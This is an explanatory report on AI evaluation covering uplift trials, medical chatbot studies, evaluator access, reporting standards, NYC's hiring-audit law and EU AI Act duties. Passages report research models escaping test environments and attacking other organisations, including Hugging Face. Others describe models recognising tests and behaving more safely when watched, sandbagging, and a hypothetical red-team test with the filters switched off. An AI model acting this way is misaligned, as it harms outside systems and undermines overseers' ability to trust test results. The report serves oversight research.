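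Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the transcripts for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, and also found that the models often gave incorrect advice. A model can apparently beat experts on an exam and still give wrong advice on a task the exam didn't cover. They found that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, so incorrect advice may be becoming less of a barrier for novices.

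Wrong information seems to have been a bigger obstacle to laboratory work, and a lack of *tacit knowledge* a smaller one, than many people had assumed. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people acquire by watching and doing, and the usual objection to the premise about knowledge is that laboratory work depends on it. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard for this reason, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it, and it was also the task on which AI seemed to help most. Completion rates fell furthest below expectations on tasks such as cloning, where choosing the right materials mattered a great deal. The objection does have some support, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

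It is less clear how much participants struggled to get good answers from the models. They averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71–2.73), though the interval is too wide to rule out a benefit from practice. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

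*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating this question because its participants worked only on computers. Novices had internet access, either alone or with models of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. AI raised their average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63–6.87), but that is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.

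On a virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts who had only the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had expert results. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, novices with AI scored 25.3% and a model alone scored 49.2%. Novices could therefore get a lot of useful knowledge from the models, but much less than the models could provide.

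These results warrant caution for several reasons. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, took the written tests. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may not have matched the novices' time. Novices with AI did clearly beat the models on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, but some of its questions were online in full and a few participants found them. On a long virology task for which everyone received the key research paper, the advantage of AI disappeared (53.4% with AI and 58.2% without AI). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper gave the internet-only group most of what AI would have added.

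Together, the two studies suggest that users did not get the full benefit of the models' knowledge, and that the benefit shrank further between computer tasks and laboratory work. The gain on the computer tasks (about 3.4 times) is larger than the estimate for a typical laboratory task (1.42 times), although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. Ratios also depend on the starting point, since a task's completion rate cannot triple if 55% of people complete it without AI.

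These results are for models from mid-2025, which are well behind today's. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them will improve. METR adds that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful, so a trial soon after release may understate what the model eventually makes possible. A new trial would be the best way to find out what has changed. METR puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, compared with estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks.

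### Medical chatbots, patients and doctors

A medical study allows a cleaner comparison because it tested the same models both alone and with members of the public using them. Andrew Bean of Oxford University, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, published it with colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave about 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and how urgently the person in the scenario should seek help. Some participants, chosen at random, used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the rest used their normal methods at home, such as a search engine.

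When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the group without chatbots. The gap was smaller for judging how urgently to seek help, where the models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2%.

The conversations help explain the loss. People often left out important symptoms, and they didn't always include the right condition in their answer even when a chatbot had mentioned it. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by an AI model. These did better than the real people and were a poor guide to how real people would do.

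Microsoft's 2026 study in *Science* appears to support the opposite conclusion. Its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

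| | Bean's study | Microsoft's study |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the AI? | Members of the public | Nobody: the system worked alone |
| Who decided which facts mattered? | The participant | The system, by asking and ordering tests |
| What was the comparison? | People without a chatbot | Physicians without AI |
| What does the result describe? | How well people assess a problem with a chatbot's help | How well a system diagnoses a simulated case |

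These results are compatible. Microsoft's system could question a case file, so it didn't have to deal with a patient who might panic, forget a symptom or misunderstand a question. Bean's participants had to decide what to tell the chatbot and which parts of its reply to believe. We can't attribute the whole difference between the studies to the human user, however, because Bean's models dated from 2024 and the cases were different. Within Bean's study, the models and scenarios were the same, so the fall from 94.9% to below 34.5% must come from the interaction between participants and models.

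A health service that wants a symptom checker for the public could conclude from Microsoft's result that such a system may be good enough to trial, but could not predict from it how the trial would turn out. Hospitals considering the system for their doctors are in much the same position, because none of the physicians in the comparison used it.

### When different methods agree

The medical study, the computer-based biology tests and the Los Angeles experiment with caseworkers had different participants, subjects and measures. In all three, people with AI generally did worse than the AI's own accuracy would suggest. Similar tests can agree simply because they share a method, as the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959, so this agreement is more persuasive than agreement among three similar benchmarks would be.

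Campbell and Fiske argued that every score reflects both the trait being measured and the method of measuring it. Two questionnaires about shyness may agree only because some people tend to give modest answers on both. If a questionnaire agrees with classmates' reports, shyness itself is a more likely explanation. Agreement between tests of the same trait, called convergent validity, is therefore more convincing when the methods differ. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods, to check that scores for the same trait from different methods agree more closely than scores for different traits from the same method.

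Suppose the benefits office has an AI judge and human experts each score 30 chatbots for accuracy and politeness. The judge's accuracy scores correlate at only 0.3 with the experts' accuracy scores, but at 0.7 with its own politeness scores. The judge is probably responding to something other than accuracy, such as a fluent style, so the office shouldn't rely on the judge's accuracy scores.

NIST's pilot seems to have had the same problem. Annotators noted whether each application gave superfluous information. The risk score for this question was 4.69 for all three applications in red-teaming and between 7.41 and 7.42 for all three in field testing. The score changed a lot with the method but hardly at all with the application, so it may reflect how NIST collected or converted the answers more than it reflects the products.

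Some arithmetic shows how much agreement is worth. Suppose the office thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot is unsafe, and it has a test that flags 80% of unsafe chatbots but also 20% of safe ones. The rule for updating is

odds after the test = odds before × (share of unsafe systems flagged ÷ share of safe systems flagged)

The odds that the chatbot is unsafe start at 1 to 4. A flag from the first test multiplies them by 4, which makes them even, or a 50% chance. If a second test with the same error rates also flags the chatbot, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the second test always makes the same mistakes as the first, its flag adds no information and the chance stays at 50%.

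Most pairs of tests fall between these extremes. Two benchmarks that share an AI judge, or that both draw on leaked questions, are nearly the same test. A benchmark and a trial with people share fewer sources of error. The ARIA design uses the same annotators at every level, which makes disagreements between levels easier to interpret but agreement less reassuring, because a bias of the annotators would affect all three levels.

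### When one result can confirm, qualify or override another

These cases suggest weighing conflicting results by first identifying the exact claim at issue. One result *confirms* another if it would probably have come out differently had the claim been false, and if the two are unlikely to share an error. It *qualifies* another if both can be true under different conditions. The biology studies qualify each other in this way. Models from 2025 could help novices with questions on a computer, but the help didn't clearly carry over to a laboratory.

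A result can *override* another only if it measures the claimed outcome more directly, concerns the same version of the system (or one that differs in ways that don't matter), and is precise enough to exclude what the other result implied. In the laboratory trial, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, with an interval of roughly 1 to 13%. That overrides the planners' assumption of 40.4% and a forecast of 27% from experts and experienced forecasters. It doesn't override a claim that AI doubles a novice's chances, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62.

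| Result | What it can override | What it can't override |
|---|---|---|
| One successful attack by a red-teamer | A claim that the system never does this | An estimate that it rarely does so in ordinary use |
| A high benchmark score | A claim that the model lacks the tested knowledge | A trial in which people didn't benefit from that knowledge |
| A low benchmark score, after serious efforts at elicitation | A claim that the model has mastered the tested material | A trial in which people did better with the model |
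| A trial that finds no clear effect | A forecast outside the trial's interval | A forecast inside the interval |

The trial is usually the strongest evidence in this table because the claims are about people. For a claim about the model itself, a test of the model alone can be stronger evidence than a trial. The chatbots in Bean's study showed medical knowledge when tested alone, but a reader who saw only the results from members of the public using them might have concluded that they knew little medicine.

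How much weight to give each kind of evaluation depends on the decision as well as the claim. A county that wants to know how its average caseworker will do should put most weight on a trial with average caseworkers. A government worried about biological weapons has to consider the most capable and persistent user, whom an average over 77 novices could miss. METR suggests that trials may be "first among equals", but not the only basis for judging risk.

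A null result can still be useful to such a government. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the laboratory trial's results and one another's predictions. Because they saw both, the trial's results may not explain all of the change.

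Suppose the benefits office has these three results. On the vendor's benchmark, the chatbot answered 90% of SNAP questions correctly. The red-teamers got it to reveal one resident's case file. In the other county's trial, caseworkers with the chatbot were three percentage points more accurate than those without it, with an uncertainty interval from four points worse to ten points better.

The leak disproves any assurance that the chatbot can't disclose case files, however good the other results are, and the vendor should fix it before the office goes further. The trial gives the office reason to rule out a sales forecast of a 15-point improvement, but not one of eight points. It also doesn't disprove the benchmark score. If 90% of the chatbot's answers are correct, the other county's caseworkers may have been ignoring good advice or asking the wrong questions, and better training might help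 more than a better chatbot. But if the vendor has replaced the underlying model since the trial, the office has less reason to rule out the 15-point improvement, and less reason to assume that the leak is the only one.

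## Evaluators, access and reporting

In the benefits office's example, the vendor ran the benchmark, a group of hired testers attacked the chatbot, and another county ran the trial. These evaluators could examine different parts of the system and had different reasons to want a good result, so the office needs to know who they were before it decides how far to trust them.

### Who does the testing

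A third-party evaluator neither developed the system nor is buying it. The term covers paid contractors, independent bodies and governments, which usually have quite different levels of access to the system.

| Evaluator | Usual access | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Unreleased models, models without safeguards, training records | Can answer the most questions, but outsiders often can't check the answers |
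| Paid contractor | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes with safeguards off | Can be thorough, but the client may choose the question and control publication |
| Independent body | Often only the public product, occasionally internal models and records | Freer to criticise, but may miss faults that deeper access would reveal |
| Government | Some unreleased models, by agreement with developers | Can test before release, but often relies on the developer's cooperation |
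| Buyer | The product on offer, often through a trial account | Close to what staff will use, but reveals little about the model underneath |

Developers' own results can be the most important and the hardest to verify. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz gives the example of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which disclosed in 2026 that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or reproduced it.

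Independent researchers who use only the public product also depend on the developer. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, companies can restrict researchers' accounts and block some of the requests that would expose safety problems.

Governments have more bargaining power. Carvao reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 such evaluations. But official testing doesn't certify that a model is safe, and the UK AISI has described the science of evaluation as too young for that.

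Buyers can test the product they will use, but often test it poorly. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that organisations tend to judge AI systems by static benchmarks, internal demonstrations or short trials, which provide little information about performance in real use.

### How access changes a result

In a hypothetical test, red-teamers send the benefits chatbot 200 requests for help with hiding income, and it refuses them all. The vendor then switches off its filters, and the underlying model helps with 120 of the same requests. The complete system resisted these attempts, but its protection depends heavily on the filters, so the office should worry about anything that might weaken them. Quoting the second result as the product's failure rate would exaggerate the risk.

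If the model had refused all 200 requests even without filters, the office would have more reason for confidence. The forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* similarly argues that users are less likely to get a model to show a dangerous ability if evaluators with somewhat deeper access can't. Deeper access matters less when an attack on the public product has already succeeded.

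Some evaluators also want to examine a model's internal computations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that doing so can reveal suppressed abilities, or hazardous knowledge that a developer tried to remove, which tests of the model's replies can't reliably detect.

Others want access to the company's records and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo says final-version tests couldn't have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

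Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited time, access and information, which makes their work less rigorous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "assurance levels", from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Labels like these could stop a company from presenting a brief inspection as a full audit.

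### Working inside AI companies

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". This is close to what the European Commission's AI Office calls *embedded evaluation*. The Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop uses the term to mean giving qualified outsiders such access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

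In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first four assessors. The terms are narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts of earlier tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions.

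Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, so if its published report mentions no serious problems, that will be evidence only about the released models. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that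 it expects the relationships to deepen.

METR had such access at Anthropic, where over 11 weeks in 2026 it examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models.

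According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could also disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This judgment is useful because METR saw the private data, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

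### Why access isn't enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure that results are useful now that leading companies have promised to give outsiders access. Access makes evidence possible, but evaluators also need a clear question, a sound method and the freedom to report what they find.

Evaluators also need a standard to judge their findings against. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access is necessary but only a first step, because developers still largely decide what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. An assessor could confirm that a company followed its own rules without showing that the rules were any good. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of developers' choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

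The Frontier Model Forum makes a related distinction between two kinds of outside assessment. A confirmatory assessment checks how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions. A robustness assessment tests the same safety claims by different methods. Transluce can run some of its own tests, but its pilot mainly reviews OpenAI's. A favourable report would therefore be better evidence that OpenAI's evaluations are sound than that its models are safe.

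### Independence and qualifications

The AI Office is developing a way to score outside evaluators on independence and qualifications. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop with experts from 19 organisations. Under the proposal, evaluators should know the field they are testing, have the necessary evaluation skills, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants were broadly positive but raised some concerns and suggested ways to score financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change.

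It makes sense to score an evaluator's independence and subject knowledge separately. A university team with no ties to a vendor could miss a serious error in SNAP advice because nobody on the team knows the rules. A former caseworker on the vendor's payroll might spot the error but feel pressure to play it down.

Evaluators can remove one source of pressure by refusing payment from the companies they assess. Miles Brundage of AVERI said the research institute took no compensation for auditing Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI's policy also rules out cash from leading AI companies and their executives. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is less strict about money, asking for a ban on payments that depend on the findings. It goes further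 in other ways, asking that evaluators have full editorial control and protection from retaliation.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, is far too weak because its employment check overlooks recent jobs and pending offers, and because it can't address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. The last objection is hard to answer. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it intends to do a larger assessment there in 2027, and the details aren't final. This doesn't show that its findings will be biased, and Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI refused, but disclosure can't remove the incentive created by wanting to be invited back.

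The benefits office faces the same problem with red-teamers who want the vendor's next contract. It could reduce the pressure on them by choosing and paying them itself, with the vendor supplying only access.

### Why developers limit access

Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Protecting trade secrets is probably the most common reason for limiting access. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, adds that outsiders could weaken the controls that prevent misuse, or see sensitive data about people.

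These concerns are legitimate, although a company could also use them to hide embarrassing results. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need confidentiality too, because developers might train on unpublished test questions if they saw them.

Technology may eventually ease the conflict. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running tests on protected hardware, which would control what information can leave and give evaluators selected signals from inside the model without revealing its parameters. This would protect the model, but it wouldn't settle who may read a company's incident records or interview its staff.

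### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In 2025 the rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. These models are now old, but the exercise illustrates how hard it is to separate a model's behaviour from the effects of the test.

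The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of OpenAI's factual questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. The difference in caution seems to have come from the models, since they faced the same questions. The set-up contributed to the number of refusals and false answers, because the models couldn't browse the web, which many users' systems can do. As with refusals on benchmarks, the ranking also depends on how unanswered questions are scored.

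Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse than o3 or its own models. But both companies had relaxed some external safeguards for the exercise, so the results describe the models more than the products. Each company also knew its own models much better than the other's, and had probably designed its tests around faults it had already seen in its own. The exercise was therefore more useful for finding problems than for ranking the two companies.

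### What a report has to state

Readers can work out such differences only if the report describes the set-up. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what defines an evaluation, including the exact version of the system, the means of access, the settings and tools, the computing budget, the source of the questions, the prompts, who or what judged the answers, the metric and the statistical analysis.

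A vendor's brochure might say only that its chatbot "scored 88% in independent testing". A usable version of this invented claim would be much longer:

> In October 2026 a university team, paid by the county, tested version 3.2 of the chatbot with its filters and web search on. The chatbot made one attempt at each of 200 unpublished SNAP cases. Two caseworkers judged 176 of the answers correct (88%, with a 95% interval of about 83 to 92%). The vendor saw the report two weeks before publication and removed nothing.

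Developers often want to see findings early. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw, but the assessor's report should then state which version had the flaw and whether anyone has retested the fix.

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, turns these requirements into a three-page template. Its designers consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A developer first explains which threat the test is relevant to, then how the test was built and marked. Next, it describes how it tried to elicit the model's capabilities, and reports the model's results and a baseline such as human experts' scores. Finally, it explains how it drew a conclusion about risk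 from these results. For the virology questions on which o3 beat most experts, a developer using the template would have had to explain why a high score on written questions should or shouldn't imply that a novice could do the laboratory work.

STREAM is for people who read reports, while Every Eval Ever, launched in 2026 by the EvalEval Coalition of researchers, is a shared format for data that computers can read. Each record lists the model, the evaluator, the settings, the score and whether a higher score is better. Evaluators can add results for individual questions, which would let a buyer make the paired comparisons that most published scores don't allow. The need for such records was clear by 2023, when Hugging Face found that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% or 48.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, depending on which software ran the test.

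Developers can still choose not to fill in a template or data format. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 later evaluations. It found that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that it got worse over time on bias and environmental effects. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers much more than evaluations, gave companies an average of about 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers changed both the indicators and the set of companies, but they give no sign that voluntary disclosure was improving.

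### When a model recognises a test

Even a complete report can mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. Apollo Research (2026) uses the term *evaluation awareness* for cases where a model distinguishes testing from real use and adapts its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely during tests.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, also described more signs that Astra detected when it was being evaluated, according to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The similar scores are therefore weaker evidence that the two models will behave equally well in ordinary use.

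An invented comparison shows how recognition can even reverse a ranking. It assumes that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in real use | 10% | 4% |
| Share of tests recognised | 80% | 0% |
| Misbehaviour measured in tests | 2% | 4% |

Model A misbehaves half as often as B in tests but two and a half times as often in real use. A regulator with a limit of 3% on the test rate would approve A instead of B, even though B is safer in use. Models' recognition that they are being tested mainly makes low rates and clean results less reliable. It has less effect on a finding that a model *can* misbehave.

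Deeper access can help. Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to examine models' internal workings, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that much of what researchers know about models deliberately underperforming comes from reading their reasoning. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, so reasoning that never mentions a test doesn't prove that the model believed the situation was real. Once a pilot is running, the benefits office can do a simpler check by scoring a random sample of residents' real conversations, with names removed, and comparing the results with those from the tests.

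## Evaluations in law and regulation

Most of the reporting templates and access agreements described above are voluntary. Lawmakers can make evaluation compulsory, but must then decide how much of the method to prescribe. New York City requires the same statistic from every employer that uses certain hiring software. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but largely lets the developers choose the tests.

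### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to assess job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

Auditors have to report an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

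impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool is right at the limit.

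Local Law 144 itself sets no limit. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The department hasn't set a test of statistical significance either. With only 100 people in each group, a 95% interval for the ratio in the example runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the result is compatible with both a serious disadvantage for women and none.

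When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), an early critique of the law's metrics, argues that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. In a hypothetical case, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 18 of whom are men, so the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

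*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also doesn't specify whether auditors should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and recruiters then hire 20 of the men and 12 of the women. The ratio for the whole process is 0.6, so two honest auditors could report very different results for the same employer.

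### What researchers and state auditors found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The 373 employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions, and employers judge for themselves whether they do. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a missing report is a violation, which is what the paper's title refers to.

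Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because reports in that study had about 30 ratios each. If 4% of ratios are low and they occur independently, a report with 30 ratios has a 71% chance of containing at least one low ratio.

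The published ratios are hard to compare even with a fixed formula. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the most-selected group is the denominator. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

The audit reports also used different kinds of data. Most relied on records of real applicants, but 16% used "test data", which in some cases was randomly generated scores. Employers can share an audit that pools their records, and an employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit that includes none of its own records. An applicant who reads the audit on a company's website may therefore learn nothing about how the tool works at that company.

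Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

selected ÷ (known + unknown) ≤ group's selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (known + unknown)

If 20 applicants of unknown sex had also applied in the first example, the women's selection rate could be from 40/120 to 60/120. With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could range from 0.67 to 1. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8, but that assumption is extreme. The share falls to 28% if the unknown applicants resemble the known ones.

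Official enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, which called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of those calls never reached the department.

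In Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the department's then commissioner had already told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Enforcement may now become stricter, because the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), has since gained staff, money and a new data analysis division.

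However, the fixed metric is easy to calculate, and it gave researchers something to count. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that the audit firm Eticas.ai built to automate the work. Most of the problems above come from what the city left open, such as which tools the law covers, whose data auditors use and where employers publish the results, and a better formula would not have fixed them.

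### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", for example by helping people to make biological weapons. Under Article 51, a model is in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Evaluators can show this with benchmarks and other technical tools, and the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

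Prompts, judges and leaked questions do not affect the amount of computation used to train a model, so a threshold based on computation avoids many of the problems with comparing test scores. But computation is an input to training, and only a rough indicator of what the model can do. A developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model that stays below the threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it lacks the relevant capabilities, but would then need evaluation results to support the argument.

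Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. This wording implies that standardised protocols exist. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the EU was the first jurisdiction to require such evaluations, but that no standards existed to ensure their quality.

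The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) partly fills this gap. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to have three qualities, all of which Paskov and colleagues had proposed. The examples in the last column are invented.

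| Quality | Meaning | How a biology test could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is correct for the test conditions | The model saw the questions in training |
| External validity | The result holds outside the test conditions | A high score on written questions doesn't carry over to laboratory work |
| Reproducibility | Others can repeat the test and get consistent results | The developer didn't keep the prompts |

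These are good criteria, but they don't specify which test to use. One company could meet them with a written exam and another with a trial of novices in a laboratory, and a regulator couldn't directly compare the two results.

Two companies can get different results from the same exam. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation, suited to the people who might misuse the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' practices with this requirement. It notes that for some weapons-related results, Anthropic reported whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded within five attempts. If a model has an independent 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it will score about 30% with one attempt and 83% with five. A company could defend reporting either figure, but only the second would exceed a 50% threshold.

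The Code also requires qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer can do without them if it can't find any after reasonable efforts, or if its model is comparably safe to one that has already met the requirements. Comparable safety depends partly on benchmark scores, so whether an outsider tests a model can depend on whether its scores can be compared with the other model's.

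### The Commission's first inquiries

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, order recalls, and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The first inquiries by the European Commission's AI Office concern testing accidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of test environments and attacked other organisations. In October the Office asked both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open that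 month or in January.

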